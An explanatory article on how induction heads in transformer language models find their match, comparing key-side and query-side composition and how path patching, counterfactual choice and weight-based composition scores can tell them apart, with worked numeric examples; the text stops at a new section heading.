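# How induction heads find their match: evidence from patching keys and queries

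## Induction heads, and how one attention head feeds another

An induction head is a small part of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It helps the model continue repeated text. If a text mentions "James Bond" and "James" appears again later, an induction head raises the predicted probability that "Bond" comes next. It does this for any pair of words, even words that rarely go together, because it uses the earlier passage rather than a stored table of common phrases.

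Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first described such heads, in two-layer models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued that these heads may account for most of a language model's in-context learning, which is its ability to predict better as the preceding text grows longer. Their evidence was causal in small models and mostly correlational in large ones. Neel Nanda, who worked on both papers, reports in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that induction heads occur in every model with more than one layer that anyone had examined, up to at least 13 billion parameters.

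An induction head needs information from a head in an earlier layer to find its target. That information can reach it in two ways, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what a head computes.

### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, called the embedding. Each layer then adds another vector to it, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream.

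An ordinary transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions, and feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each position separately. Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only transformers because they had made much less progress in understanding feed-forward layers. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the next-token probabilities.

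The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head typically works with 64 or 128. One position can therefore hold several facts at once, such as "the token here is *sat*", "this is position 1" and "the token before this one is *cat*". A later head can read just one of these. What a head writes stays available to all later layers unless some component deletes it.

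An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel. From the stream x_i at position i, a head computes three vectors by multiplying with three learned matrices:

- the query, W_Q x_i, which encodes what position i looks for;
- the key, W_K x_i, which encodes what position i offers to be matched on;
- the value, W_V x_i, which holds what other positions will receive if they attend to position i.

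The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives an attention score. The softmax function then turns the scores of position i into positive weights that add up to one, spread over position i itself and the positions before it. Written for all positions at once, the attention pattern is

A = softmax(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)

apart from a constant scaling factor. The head's output at position i is the sum, over all positions j, of A_ij W_O W_V x_j, where W_O is a fourth learned matrix that maps the result back into the stream.

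The four matrices appear only in two products. The QK circuit, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what the head writes when it attends to a given position. Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the two separately. They imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, each head is a linear function of the stream. The receiving position affects how much weight each source position gets, but not what information is moved from that source.

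This separation causes visible errors in one-layer models. A head that raises the probability of both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind", because it copies the same information from "keep" whether the receiving token is "in" or "at".

### Two tests for induction

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties it must show on a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat of that sequence. The first is prefix matching, which means the head attends to the token that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current token. The second is copying, which means the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. For example, given [A][B]...[A], the head attends to [B] and makes [B] more likely.

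The tests use random tokens because a cruder head could pass them on ordinary text. Some heads attend to any earlier word that could plausibly come next, and in normal prose that word is often the right one. In a random sequence, no token is a more plausible continuation than another, so attending this way doesn't help. Heads in real models pass the tests to varying degrees, but Olsson and colleagues found a clear subset that scores far above chance.

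Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, give a formula for each test. Their matching score is the share of a head's total attention that falls on positions whose preceding token equals the current one, so it runs from 0 to 1. Their copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues of the matrix W_U W_O W_V W_E, divided by the sum of their absolute values. This matrix leads from a token's embedding (W_E) through the head to the logits (W_U). A score near 1 means that attended tokens tend to raise their own probability. This is good evidence of copying but not proof because, as Elhage and colleagues had already pointed out, a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logit of some tokens it should copy.

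In GPT-2 small, an openly available 12-layer model from OpenAI, Li and colleagues found several heads with high matching scores. Head 1 of layer 5 had the highest score. During the first pass through the random tokens, this head attends mostly to the special token at the start of the text. During the repeat, its attention moves to the token that followed the current token in the first pass.

Both tests check only what a head does, so a head could pass them perfectly using either of the two methods described below.

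### Why one layer cannot do it

In the text "cat sat on cat", with positions numbered 0 to 3, an induction head at the current position, 3, should attend to position 1 and predict "sat".

In the first layer, the stream at each position contains only the token there and perhaps its position. The key at position 1 can therefore encode "sat" and "position 1", and the query at position 3 can encode "cat" and "position 3". The key doesn't encode that "cat" came just before "sat", so the head has nothing to match. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the [B] and the second [A] share no information at the outset. A first-layer head could attend from the second "cat" to the first one, but copying from there yields "cat". It could also attend two positions back, which gives the right answer here but the wrong one if the gap changes.

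Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove this intuition in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. They define a transformer's size as the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of numerical precision. To solve the task on inputs of length n, a one-layer transformer's size must grow at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of n.

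The proof uses a game for two players. Alice holds a string of k bits, Bob holds a number between 1 and k, and Bob must learn the bit at that place from a single message. Alice cannot reliably send him that bit in a message shorter than k bits, since she does not know his number. The players build an input in which a marker from Bob precedes each of Alice's bits. The marker is a question mark at the place given by Bob's number and a zero everywhere else, and one more question mark closes the sequence. Solving the induction task at that last position means outputting the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer model, each earlier position contributes a separate term to the attention sum, so Alice can add up the terms for her positions without knowing Bob's markers and send him the totals. The length of this message is proportional to the transformer's size, so if a small transformer solved the task,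 Alice could send too few bits for Bob to learn his bit reliably, and he would still learn it. The argument fails for two layers, because by the second layer the stream at each of Alice's positions can already contain the marker next to it.

Training experiments match the theory. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained attention-only models with one, two and three layers and measured how much repeating a random sequence improved their predictions. The improvement stayed near zero throughout training in the one-layer models. The deeper models also started near zero but showed strong induction after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps.

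### Composition: three inputs, three ways in

Two attention heads compose when the later one makes real use of the earlier one's output. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, one for each of a head's inputs. The later head uses the earlier head's output to compute its keys in K-composition, its queries in Q-composition, and its values in V-composition.

A little algebra shows where each one enters. Let e_i be the embedding at position i and r_i what an earlier head has added there, so that the stream is e_i + r_i. The later head's score from position i to position j is then a sum of four terms:

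e_i^T W_QK e_j + e_i^T W_QK r_j + r_i^T W_QK e_j + r_i^T W_QK r_j

A one-layer model has only the first term. The second term is K-composition, where only the key uses the earlier head's output. The third is Q-composition, where only the query does. In the fourth, both do. Researchers can estimate how much K-composition and Q-composition each matter by replacing the earlier head's output in only the keys or only the queries (path patching), or by comparing the two heads' weight matrices (composition scores).

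V-composition leaves the later head's attention pattern unchanged and affects only what that head passes on. Two heads joined this way act like a single "virtual" head that moves information in two hops. Such virtual heads contributed little in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed. The hard part of induction is finding position 1, so the K and Q terms are the ones that matter.

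### Two algorithms, one answer

Both known algorithms solve "cat sat on cat" with two heads. They differ in where the first head writes and in what it writes.

The key route starts with a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one just before it and writes that token's identity into the current position. At position 1 it writes "cat", in a part of the stream that later heads can read as "the token before this one". At position 2 it writes "sat", and at position 3 "on". The induction head, in a later layer, forms its query at position 3 from the token found there, "cat". It compares this with keys built from the previous-token head's output, and the key at position 1 matches. The head then copies the value at position 1, which comes from that position's own token, "sat". Key and value thus draw on different facts stored at the same place. (Position 0 has no predecessor,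 a complication that real models mostly avoid by having a special start token there.)

The query route starts with a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to earlier copies of the same token. From position 3 it attends to position 0, because both hold "cat". It copies the position rather than the word, so the stream at position 3 now contains "position 0". The induction head's QK circuit shifts this pointer forward by one, which amounts to a rotation for common position encodings, and the query becomes "position 1". The key at position 1 only has to encode its own position. The head again attends to position 1 and copies "sat". Nanda calls this pointer arithmetic, after the programming technique of storing an address and adding to it.

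| | Key route | Query route |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head | previous-token head | duplicate-token head |
| Its attention | from position 1 to position 0 | from position 3 to position 0 |
| What it writes, and where | "cat", into position 1 | "position 0", into position 3 |
| Induction head's query at position 3 | "cat" | "position 1" |
| Induction head's key at position 1 | "preceded by cat" | "position 1" |
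| Token copied | "sat" | "sat" |

A duplicate-token head can't work by matching equal tokens alone, because the current token matches itself at least as well as it matches any earlier copy. As Nanda notes, the head needs a second calculation that favours positions other than the current one.

### What each route demands of the position encoding

The key route uses position only once, when the previous-token head finds its neighbour. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) shows this with a two-layer construction that has one head per layer. The first layer uses only relative position to place each token next to its predecessor in the stream, and the second layer compares only content. Any position encoding that lets a head attend one step back is therefore enough. The previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head, but the layers need not be adjacent, because the stream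 carries the previous token's identity through any layers between them. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports that this order emerged in a trained model. Every head had negligible scores at training step 120, but by step 200 the first layer had previous-token heads and the second had induction heads.

The query route also requires position information in the residual stream, because the duplicate-token head must copy a position through its values, which are read from the stream. GPT-2 meets this condition because it adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. Many other models leave position out of the stream. The Shortformer scheme adds position vectors only to the inputs of the queries and keys, and rotary encodings, now widespread, also act on queries and keys. Heads in such models can use position to decide where to attend, but their values have no ready-made position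 to carry.

In the earliest evidence, Elhage and colleagues found K-composition behind the induction heads of their two-layer model. But that model used a positional scheme like Shortformer's, which by their own account rules out pointer arithmetic, so the result doesn't show which mechanism the heads would use if both were available.

The restriction is not absolute. A causal model, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, could in principle compute a token's position from the number of positions it can attend to. Nanda explored this in a toy model and raises the possibility that a rotary model could reconstruct positions this way and then use the query route, but he does not show that any does. He also observes that models with learned position vectors, including GPT-2, form induction heads less easily. He guesses that having two available solutions weakens the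 training signal towards either one.

### Q-composition without the query route

In the broad sense, Q-composition occurs whenever a head's query draws on an earlier head's output, whatever that output contains. The query route is a special case in which the earlier head supplies a position and the later head adds one to it. Some of the literature treats the two terms as synonyms. Li and colleagues, for instance, use "Q-composition" for the specific algorithm with the duplicate-token head.

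The difference shows up even in heads that follow the key route. Some induction heads match on more than one token, so that after "the black cat" they prefer an earlier "black cat" to an earlier "white cat". The query must then include the token before the current one, which would most naturally come from a previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues suggest that some two-layer models do something like this, using one head that looks one token back for the query and another that looks further back for the key. Measuring such an induction head would show Q-composition, even though the head uses no position pointer.

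Masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one, provide a clearer case. Every hidden position holds the same mask symbol, so the token there cannot supply a useful query. Catruna and Radoi found that heads attending to the neighbouring tokens write the neighbour's identity both at the mask and in the earlier passage, and the induction head matches the two. This combines Q-composition and K-composition, both of which carry token identity.

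Finding a duplicate-token head is also not enough to show that an induction head uses the query route. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) found that the main output of one such head in a trained model is a signal meaning "this token is a duplicate". Many later heads could use that signal, but it contains no position, so an induction head could not compute "position 1" from it. Evidence for the query route therefore has to show that the earlier head feeds the induction head's query, that it delivers a position, and that changing this position moves the induction head's attention accordingly.

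## Testing which input matters: patching keys and queries separately

Activation patching tests which parts of a model a behaviour depends on. A researcher runs the model on one text, saves some of its activations, then runs it on a second text while overwriting the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If the output changes, those activations carry information that differs between the two texts and affects the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer patching to deleting a component because carefully chosen texts can differ in one fact while sharing the rest. Distinguishing K-composition from Q-composition requires an unusually narrow patch.

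### Why coarser replacements fall short

Overwriting a head's whole output changes the input to every later component that reads from the residual stream. In "cat sat on cat", the previous-token head's output at position 1 can enter the induction head's key, and its output at position 3 can enter the query. Either output can also reach the induction head through a third head, or change the logits without passing through the induction head. Induction heads that match two tokens in a row may need previous-token information in both the key and the query. If overwriting the previous-token head's output damages induction, this shows that induction depends on that head, but not which type of composition is involved.

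*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads at once from each of three language models and measured how often the model's top prediction was correct on a synthetic induction task. In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero, while removing the same number of random heads gave 4.40%. In OLMoE 1B-7B, it fell from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing random heads also cut it to 1.30%. The paper takes this as confirmation that previous-token heads build the induction heads' keys. That is a reasonable reading, but the results could be the same if the previous-token heads fed the queries.

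Replacing the induction head's whole query doesn't distinguish the routes either, because both algorithms start from the current token. Suppose the new query comes from a run on "cat sat on dog". Under the key route, the query now encodes "dog", and no key encodes "preceded by dog". Under the query route, the duplicate-token head found no earlier "dog", so the query contains no pointer. Attention to position 1 collapses in both cases.

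A whole-key patch is a little more informative. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies a model that processes images and text, defines a patch that recomputes a single head's attention scores from the original query and another input's keys, leaving the values and all other heads unchanged. Four heads share each set of keys in that model, so the patch has to change the keys for one head without changing them for the other three. If such a patch at position 1 changed an induction head's attention, the key there would have to encode more than a position. The patch would not show which earlier component added that information.

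A test of composition therefore needs a single path, from one earlier head into one input of the later head at one position.

### The path patching algorithm

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced path patching in a study of how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The method needs an original text, a counterfactual text, a sender (the earlier head) and a receiver (which can be a later head's key, query or value).

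Suppose the original prompt is "cat sat on cat" and the counterfactual is "dog sat on cat". The sender is the previous-token head, and the receiver is the induction head's key at position 1. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the model on both texts and save all activations. On the counterfactual, the previous-token head writes "dog" into position 1 instead of "cat".
2. Prepare a new run on the original text. Fix the output of every attention head at its original value, except the sender's, which gets its counterfactual value.
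3. Carry out this run, recomputing the MLPs and the layer norms (operations that rescale the stream before a component reads it), so that both respond to the change.
4. Compute the receiver's key from the altered stream and save it. It now encodes "preceded by dog". The induction head's output stays fixed in this run, so the new key has no effect yet.
5. Run the model on the original text one last time with the saved key inserted. The sender has its ordinary output again, and everything after the receiver computes normally.

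The effect of the path is the difference between the last run and an ordinary run. Wang and colleagues measured this effect as the change in logit difference (the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one), averaged over more than 200 pairs of texts. The induction head's attention to position 1 is a more direct measure of composition.

Fixing the other heads cuts every path from the sender through a third head to the receiver. It also limits the test to one position, because only attention moves information between positions. With the other heads fixed, what the sender writes at other positions can't reach the key at position 1. Restoring the sender in the last run removes any effect it has on the output without going through the receiver.

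The patch's effect can still pass through MLPs, so in GPT-2 a positive result can mean that the induction head read the sender's output after an MLP transformed it. Attention-only transformers don't have this ambiguity because they have no MLPs.

The query test uses the same two texts, but the sender is now the duplicate-token head and the receiver is the induction head's query at position 3. The text "dog sat on cat" has no earlier "cat", so the pointer to position 0 is missing. The current token is "cat" in both texts, so the part of the query that the key route depends on doesn't change.

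Researchers still use this approach on newer models. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used it in Gemma-2-2B to trace a chain of four groups of heads and to distinguish a link that runs through queries from links that run through values.

### What each route predicts

Some invented numbers make the predictions concrete. Suppose a match gives an attention score of 6 and every other position scores 0. Position 3 can attend to four positions, including itself, so its attention to position 1 is

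e^6 / (e^6 + 3) = 0.993

If the match disappears, all four scores are 0 and the attention to position 1 is 0.25.

| Patch | Attention to position 1, key route | Attention to position 1, query route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Previous-token head to key at position 1 | 0.25 | 0.993 |
| Duplicate-token head to query at position 3 | 0.993 | 0.25 |
| Whole query, taken from "cat sat on dog" | 0.25 | 0.25 |

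The two path patches have opposite effects under the two routes, while the whole-query patch has the same effect under both. In a real model, the floor would differ from 0.25 because heads without a match tend to attend to the start of the text instead of spreading their attention evenly.

A null result on one path is weak evidence for the other route. If patching the previous-token head into the key changes nothing, the induction head may still use the key route through a different previous-token head. Support for the query route has to come from showing that patching the query path disrupts the induction head's matching.

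### Saturation and redundancy

A head could also use both routes. Let each contribute 3 to the score at position 1, so that the total is again 6. Removing one route leaves

e^3 / (e^3 + 3) = 0.870

and removing both leaves 0.25. The single patch takes away half of the score but lowers the attention by only 0.12. The two single effects add up to about 0.25, while the joint effect is 0.74. With stronger routes the effect of one patch almost vanishes: if each contributed 6, removing one would lower the attention from 0.99998 to 0.993. A researcher who patched one path at a time could conclude that neither mattered.

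The softmax causes this because once one score is far above the rest, its weight is already close to 1 and barely responds to changes in that score. Recording the score before the softmax as well solves the problem, since removing a route lowers that score by exactly the amount the route contributed.

Saturation causes more trouble for fast approximations. Running a large model separately for every component takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that these estimates miss many important keys and queries in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model. They point out that when only one key varies, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. In the worked example, the slope at an attention weight of 0.993 is about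 0.007, so a gradient estimate would predict that removing the whole score of 6 lowers the weight by 0.04, when the true drop is 0.74. Kramár and colleagues correct for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly, for instance from the original keys and the counterfactual queries, and using gradients only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less compute than two extra runs.

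Redundancy between heads can also hide a dependence. If two previous-token heads write the same information into position 1, removing one may leave enough information for the match. Later heads can also compensate. When Wang and colleagues removed all three heads that normally copy "Mary" to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Compensation in later layers can mask an effect on the logits, but it cannot change the attention pattern of an induction head in an earlier layer, which is another reason to measure that pattern directly.

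Patching several senders together helps detect contributions that redundancy hides when each is patched alone. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) patched 19 heads in each of three code-writing models, first singly, then together. The joint effect was 1.41, 1.00 and 1.53 times the sum of the single effects. Most of the heads that mattered in those models were not induction heads, but the same comparison can be made for any set of patches. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* ranks all 1,152 heads by their single effects and then patches the top ones together, in sets of up to 128 or 256. This ranking could still miss a head whose contribution is masked by another head.

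### Looking for damage, or for preserved behaviour

The tests so far corrupt one path and check for damage to see whether that path is necessary. The reverse test corrupts everything except the hypothesized paths. If the behaviour survives, those paths are sufficient for it.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised path patching to do this. They rewrite the model's computation so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers f_0 and f_1, each of which adds its output to a running total. Its output is

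f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. A researcher can give the original text to the copies on the claimed paths and the counterfactual text to the rest.

For the key route, the three claimed paths would run from the token at position 3 to the query, from the token at position 0 through the previous-token head to the key at position 1, and from the token at position 1 to the value. If the induction head still copies "sat" when every other path carries unrelated text, these three paths are enough to produce the copying.

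Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a hypothesis by the average change in output it leaves unexplained. They divide that change by the average change when no path keeps the original text, then subtract the ratio from one. A score of 100% means the claimed paths reproduce the behaviour on every example. The score can be negative because a partly corrupted model can behave worse than a fully corrupted one. They applied the method to induction heads in a two-layer model and found that the simplest version of the key route explained only part of the behaviour.

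The same score, applied to the attention of the head with two equal routes, shows that either test can mislead when used alone. Keeping only the key route gives an attention of 0.870, which is 83% of the way from 0.25 to 0.993. Keeping only the query route also gives 83%. Two rival accounts, one crediting the keys and the other the queries, would each look mostly right, and removing either route would cause only 17% damage in the test for necessity. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a majority vote among identical voters, where any majority fully explains the outcome and the remaining voters seem irrelevant.

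The result also depends on which run is patched. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish noising, which puts counterfactual activations into the original run, from denoising, which puts original activations into the counterfactual run. For the head with two equal routes, noising one route lowers the attention only from 0.993 to 0.870, while denoising one route raises it from 0.25 to 0.870. Denoising is therefore better at detecting redundant routes.

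The opposite holds for a head that needs both inputs at once, like the induction heads that Catruna and Radoi found in masked diffusion models. If the match disappears when either input is missing, the pattern is as follows.

| How the head uses its query and key inputs | Both intact | One intact | Neither intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two separate routes, 3 each | 0.993 | 0.870 | 0.25 |
| Matches the query input against the key input | 0.993 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

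Here noising either input causes the full damage, and denoising only one has no effect. Damage on both the key path and the query path can therefore come from a single algorithm that needs both inputs, so it does not show that the head combines the key route with the query route.

The matching head acts as an AND gate, and a pair of fully redundant routes acts as an OR gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that, for an AND gate, noising recovers both inputs, while denoising one input at a time recovers only one or neither. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends combining noising and denoising for this reason.

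Automated searches have the same problem. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from the output and deletes each connection if removing it changes the output by less than a set threshold. ACDC can treat a head's query, key and value as separate nodes, so in principle it could identify the type of composition directly. But in a toy model with an OR gate, it found only one of the two inputs. It deleted the first one it tried, because the second was enough on its own, and then had to keep the second. If a head had two redundant routes, such a search could keep either one, depending on the order in which it tried them.

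### Choosing the counterfactual

Patching can test only what differs between the two texts. The counterfactuals "dog sat on cat" and "cat sat on dog" both remove the repeat, but only the first tests the key path. With "dog sat on cat", the previous-token head writes a different word into position 1. With "cat sat on dog", it still writes "cat" there, so patching its output into the key would change nothing, even if the key route were the only one in use.

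Swapping words also fails to reveal dependence on position. The query route needs the key at position 1 to encode its position, but that position stays the same in any text of equal length. Conmy and colleagues had this problem with two small transformers compiled from known programs. Their method missed every component that depended only on position unless they randomised the position vectors in the counterfactual.

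Wang and colleagues made a matched counterfactual for each sentence by replacing its names with three unrelated ones, which removed the repetition and kept the grammar. To remove a whole component, they replaced its activation with the average over such sentences. An average over the original sentences would have kept the information that a name is repeated, because all of them repeat one. They decided against setting activations to zero because later components may rely on an activation's usual average, and because zeros gave noisy results in practice.

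Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for patching in activations from other randomly chosen inputs. On this view, a component is unimportant if its activations carry no information relevant to the task, even if the model would work less well without it. Resampling keeps the activations' usual statistics and breaks only their link to the current input.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes how replacing an activation with its mean or with zero can hide a real dependence. For example, a model trained with dropout might normally use module M2 but switch to a backup, M3, when M2's output is zero. Setting M2's output to zero triggers the backup, so M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling it supplies plausible but wrong information, so the backup stays off and performance falls. Resampling is also harsher than removal because it can add a misleading signal as well as remove the right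 one, and the measured damage includes both effects.

Measured results do shift with the method:

- *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched heads in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. Head 0 of layer 3, which Wang and colleagues identified as a duplicate-token head, stood out when random noise corrupted the input and the measure was logit difference or probability. It did not stand out when the corrupted text came from replacing tokens.
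- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits seemed to work better on the kind of input they came from. The advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampled activations, in none with means, and vanished with zeros.
- In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), some circuits that researchers had selected using counterfactual activations scored 0.00 with means. A circuit for the same task in another model still scored 0.92.
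- Conmy and colleagues recovered the circuits of their compiled models perfectly with zeros, having done poorly with counterfactual activations. On a task of completing Python documentation, zeros gave a larger circuit that matched the model far less well.

Using a different counterfactual does not necessarily invalidate the explanation. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of counterfactual in a protein model that detects repeated sequences, and concluded that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism behind it. For induction heads, getting the same result with several counterfactuals would be better evidence than a large effect with one.

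Averaging over examples can also hide evidence against a false hypothesis. If a patch raises the loss on some texts and lowers it on others, the changes can cancel out. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023) reports the same problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid it by taking the absolute change on each example before averaging.

A well-chosen counterfactual can also separate two signals from the same head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 40-". The model completed these prompts with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of head 6 in layer 5 lowered this to 82.5%, but replacing the number in that input with another number left it at 88.0%. This fits their guess that the head helps signal that a number is present, whichever number it is.

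Duplicate-token heads raise the same ambiguity. A counterfactual without a repeat removes both the duplicate signal and the position of the earlier occurrence, so damage from patching it into the query doesn't establish the query route. "Sat cat on cat" keeps the repeat but moves the first "cat" to position 1. If the induction head uses the position as a pointer, patching the duplicate-token head's output from this text into the query moves the induction head's attention target from position 1 to position 2. In the worked example, attention to position 2 rises to 0.993 and the head copies "on" instead of "sat". If the head uses only the duplicate signal, the patch changes nothing, because both texts contain that signal.

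## Reading the composition type from the weights of a two-layer model

Path patching requires running a model on chosen texts, but in an attention-only model, a researcher can learn a good deal about composition from the weights alone, because only linear maps connect one head's output to a later head's queries and keys. Layer normalization is a partial exception because it rescales the residual stream by a factor that depends on the input, though the rest of it folds into the weights. Elhage and colleagues identified the composition in their two-layer model from its weights. Their models typically have 12 heads per layer and 64 dimensions per head, which gives a residual stream of 768 dimensions.

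### Expanding the attention score

Splitting the score x_i^T W_QK x_j into four terms shows where an earlier head's output enters, but not which tokens each term compares. Writing out the input of a second-layer head in full makes this visible:

x_i = W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_k A^h_ik W^h_OV W_E t_k

Here t_i is a vector as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token at position i and zeros elsewhere. A^h_ik is the weight with which first-layer head h attends from position i to position k. Inserting this sum for both x_i and x_j and multiplying out gives many terms of the same form, which Elhage and colleagues write as A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. The symbol ⊗, a tensor product, serves here as bookkeeping. A_q records which positions the query's information came from, A_k does the same for the key, and W assigns a score to every pair of tokens. Each term adds

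Σ_k Σ_l (A_q)_ik (A_k)_jl t_k^T W t_l

to the score from i to j. If A_q or A_k is the identity matrix Id, the information on that side has not moved between positions.

| Term | Type | W |
|---|---|---|
| Id ⊗ Id ⊗ W | direct comparison of two tokens | W_E^T W_QK W_E |
| Id ⊗ A^h ⊗ W | K-composition with head h | W_E^T W_QK W^h_OV W_E |
| A^h ⊗ Id ⊗ W | Q-composition with head h | W_E^T (W^h_OV)^T W_QK W_E |
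| A^h ⊗ A^g ⊗ W | both, with head h in the query and head g in the key | W_E^T (W^h_OV)^T W_QK W^g_OV W_E |

With 12 heads in the first layer, a second-layer head has 169 terms: one direct, 12 for K-composition, 12 for Q-composition and 144 for both at once.

A minimal induction head needs only one of these terms, Id ⊗ A^prev ⊗ W, where A^prev is the attention pattern of a previous-token head. At the end of "cat sat on cat", this term compares "cat" with the token before each candidate position. That token is "cat" for position 1, "sat" for position 2 and "on" for position 3. If W gives its highest scores to equal tokens, position 1 gets the highest score.

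No other simple term does this with token identities. The direct term compares "cat" with the token at each position, so it finds both occurrences of "cat" and not the word after the first one. Moving the previous-token head to the query side, as in A^prev ⊗ Id ⊗ W, shifts the search the wrong way, because the query then contains "on" and the head matches that. A duplicate-token head on the query side would fetch "cat", which the query already has. For Q-composition to work with token identity alone, a first-layer head would have to attend from the second "cat" to "sat", which one layer cannot do. The query route that moves a position instead is not available in this model.

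### The composition score

For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, W has about 2.5 billion entries, far too many to read for every pair of heads. Elhage and colleagues therefore begin with one number per pair and type of composition:

K-score = ||W_QK W_OV||_F / (||W_QK||_F ||W_OV||_F)

Q-score = ||W_QK^T W_OV||_F / (||W_QK^T||_F ||W_OV||_F)

W_QK belongs to the later head and W_OV to the earlier one. The Frobenius norm ||·||_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) interpret it more intuitively as the root-mean-square length of a matrix's output when the inputs point evenly in all directions. The numerator thus measures how much of the earlier head's output gets through the later head's QK circuit, and the denominator divides out the overall size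 of the two matrices. The Q-score has a transpose because the query multiplies W_QK from the left.

The K-score uses the whole matrix W_QK, although keys come from W_K alone. As Wang (2026) explains in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, a score built from W_K alone would count directions that the keys contain but no query responds to, even though these have no effect on attention.

Both scores lie between 0 and 1, because the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms. A real head can communicate perfectly and still score far below 1. Wang shows that a score of 1 requires two rank-one matrices, each using a single direction, and that these directions must align up to sign. Two 64-dimensional heads that align perfectly in all 64 dimensions, with equal strength in each, score 1/√64 = 0.125. The blog post *formalizing composition* describes an alternative denominator that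 Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed, under which such a pair would score 1.

Wang proves that if the two heads' matrices have random orientations in a stream of d dimensions, the average squared score is exactly 1/d. For 768 dimensions, this corresponds to a score of about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues correct for this chance level by subtracting the average score they measured for random matrices of the same shapes. They report that most heads compose much less than random matrices would, so most corrected scores are negative.

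The two scores also limit the 144 terms that involve both the query and the key. Wang proves that when one head feeds both, the normalized size of that term is at most the smaller of the head's K-score and Q-score. The same inequality holds when two different heads feed the query and the key. A search can therefore start with the one-sided scores. Later work found weaknesses in the score when applied to trained language models, but a very small example shows what it can and cannot detect.

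### A two-dimensional example

Let the residual stream have two dimensions, with unit vectors e1 and e2. The first dimension holds the current token, encoded as +1 for "cat", -1 for "sat" and 0 for "on". The second is empty until a previous-token head writes to it.

The previous-token head has W_OV = e2 e1^T, so it reads the first dimension and writes to the second. The induction head has W_QK = e1 e2^T, which compares the first dimension of the query position with the second dimension of the key position. The two products are

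W_QK W_OV = e1 (e2^T e2) e1^T = e1 e1^T

W_QK^T W_OV = e2 (e1^T e2) e1^T = 0

All the nonzero matrices here have norm 1, so the K-score is 1 and the Q-score is 0. The weights alone identify this as K-composition. At the end of "cat sat on cat", the attention scores for positions 0 to 3 are 0, 1, -1 and 0, so the head attends most to position 1, as it should.

If we flip one sign, so that W_OV = -e2 e1^T, the product becomes -e1 e1^T and the attention scores become 0, -1, 1 and 0. The head now attends most to position 2, which follows "sat", and least to the correct position. The K-score is still 1, because the norm squares every entry. A high K-score therefore shows that the later head's keys read the earlier head's output, but not that the head uses this output to find matches.

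### Eigenvalues as a test for matching

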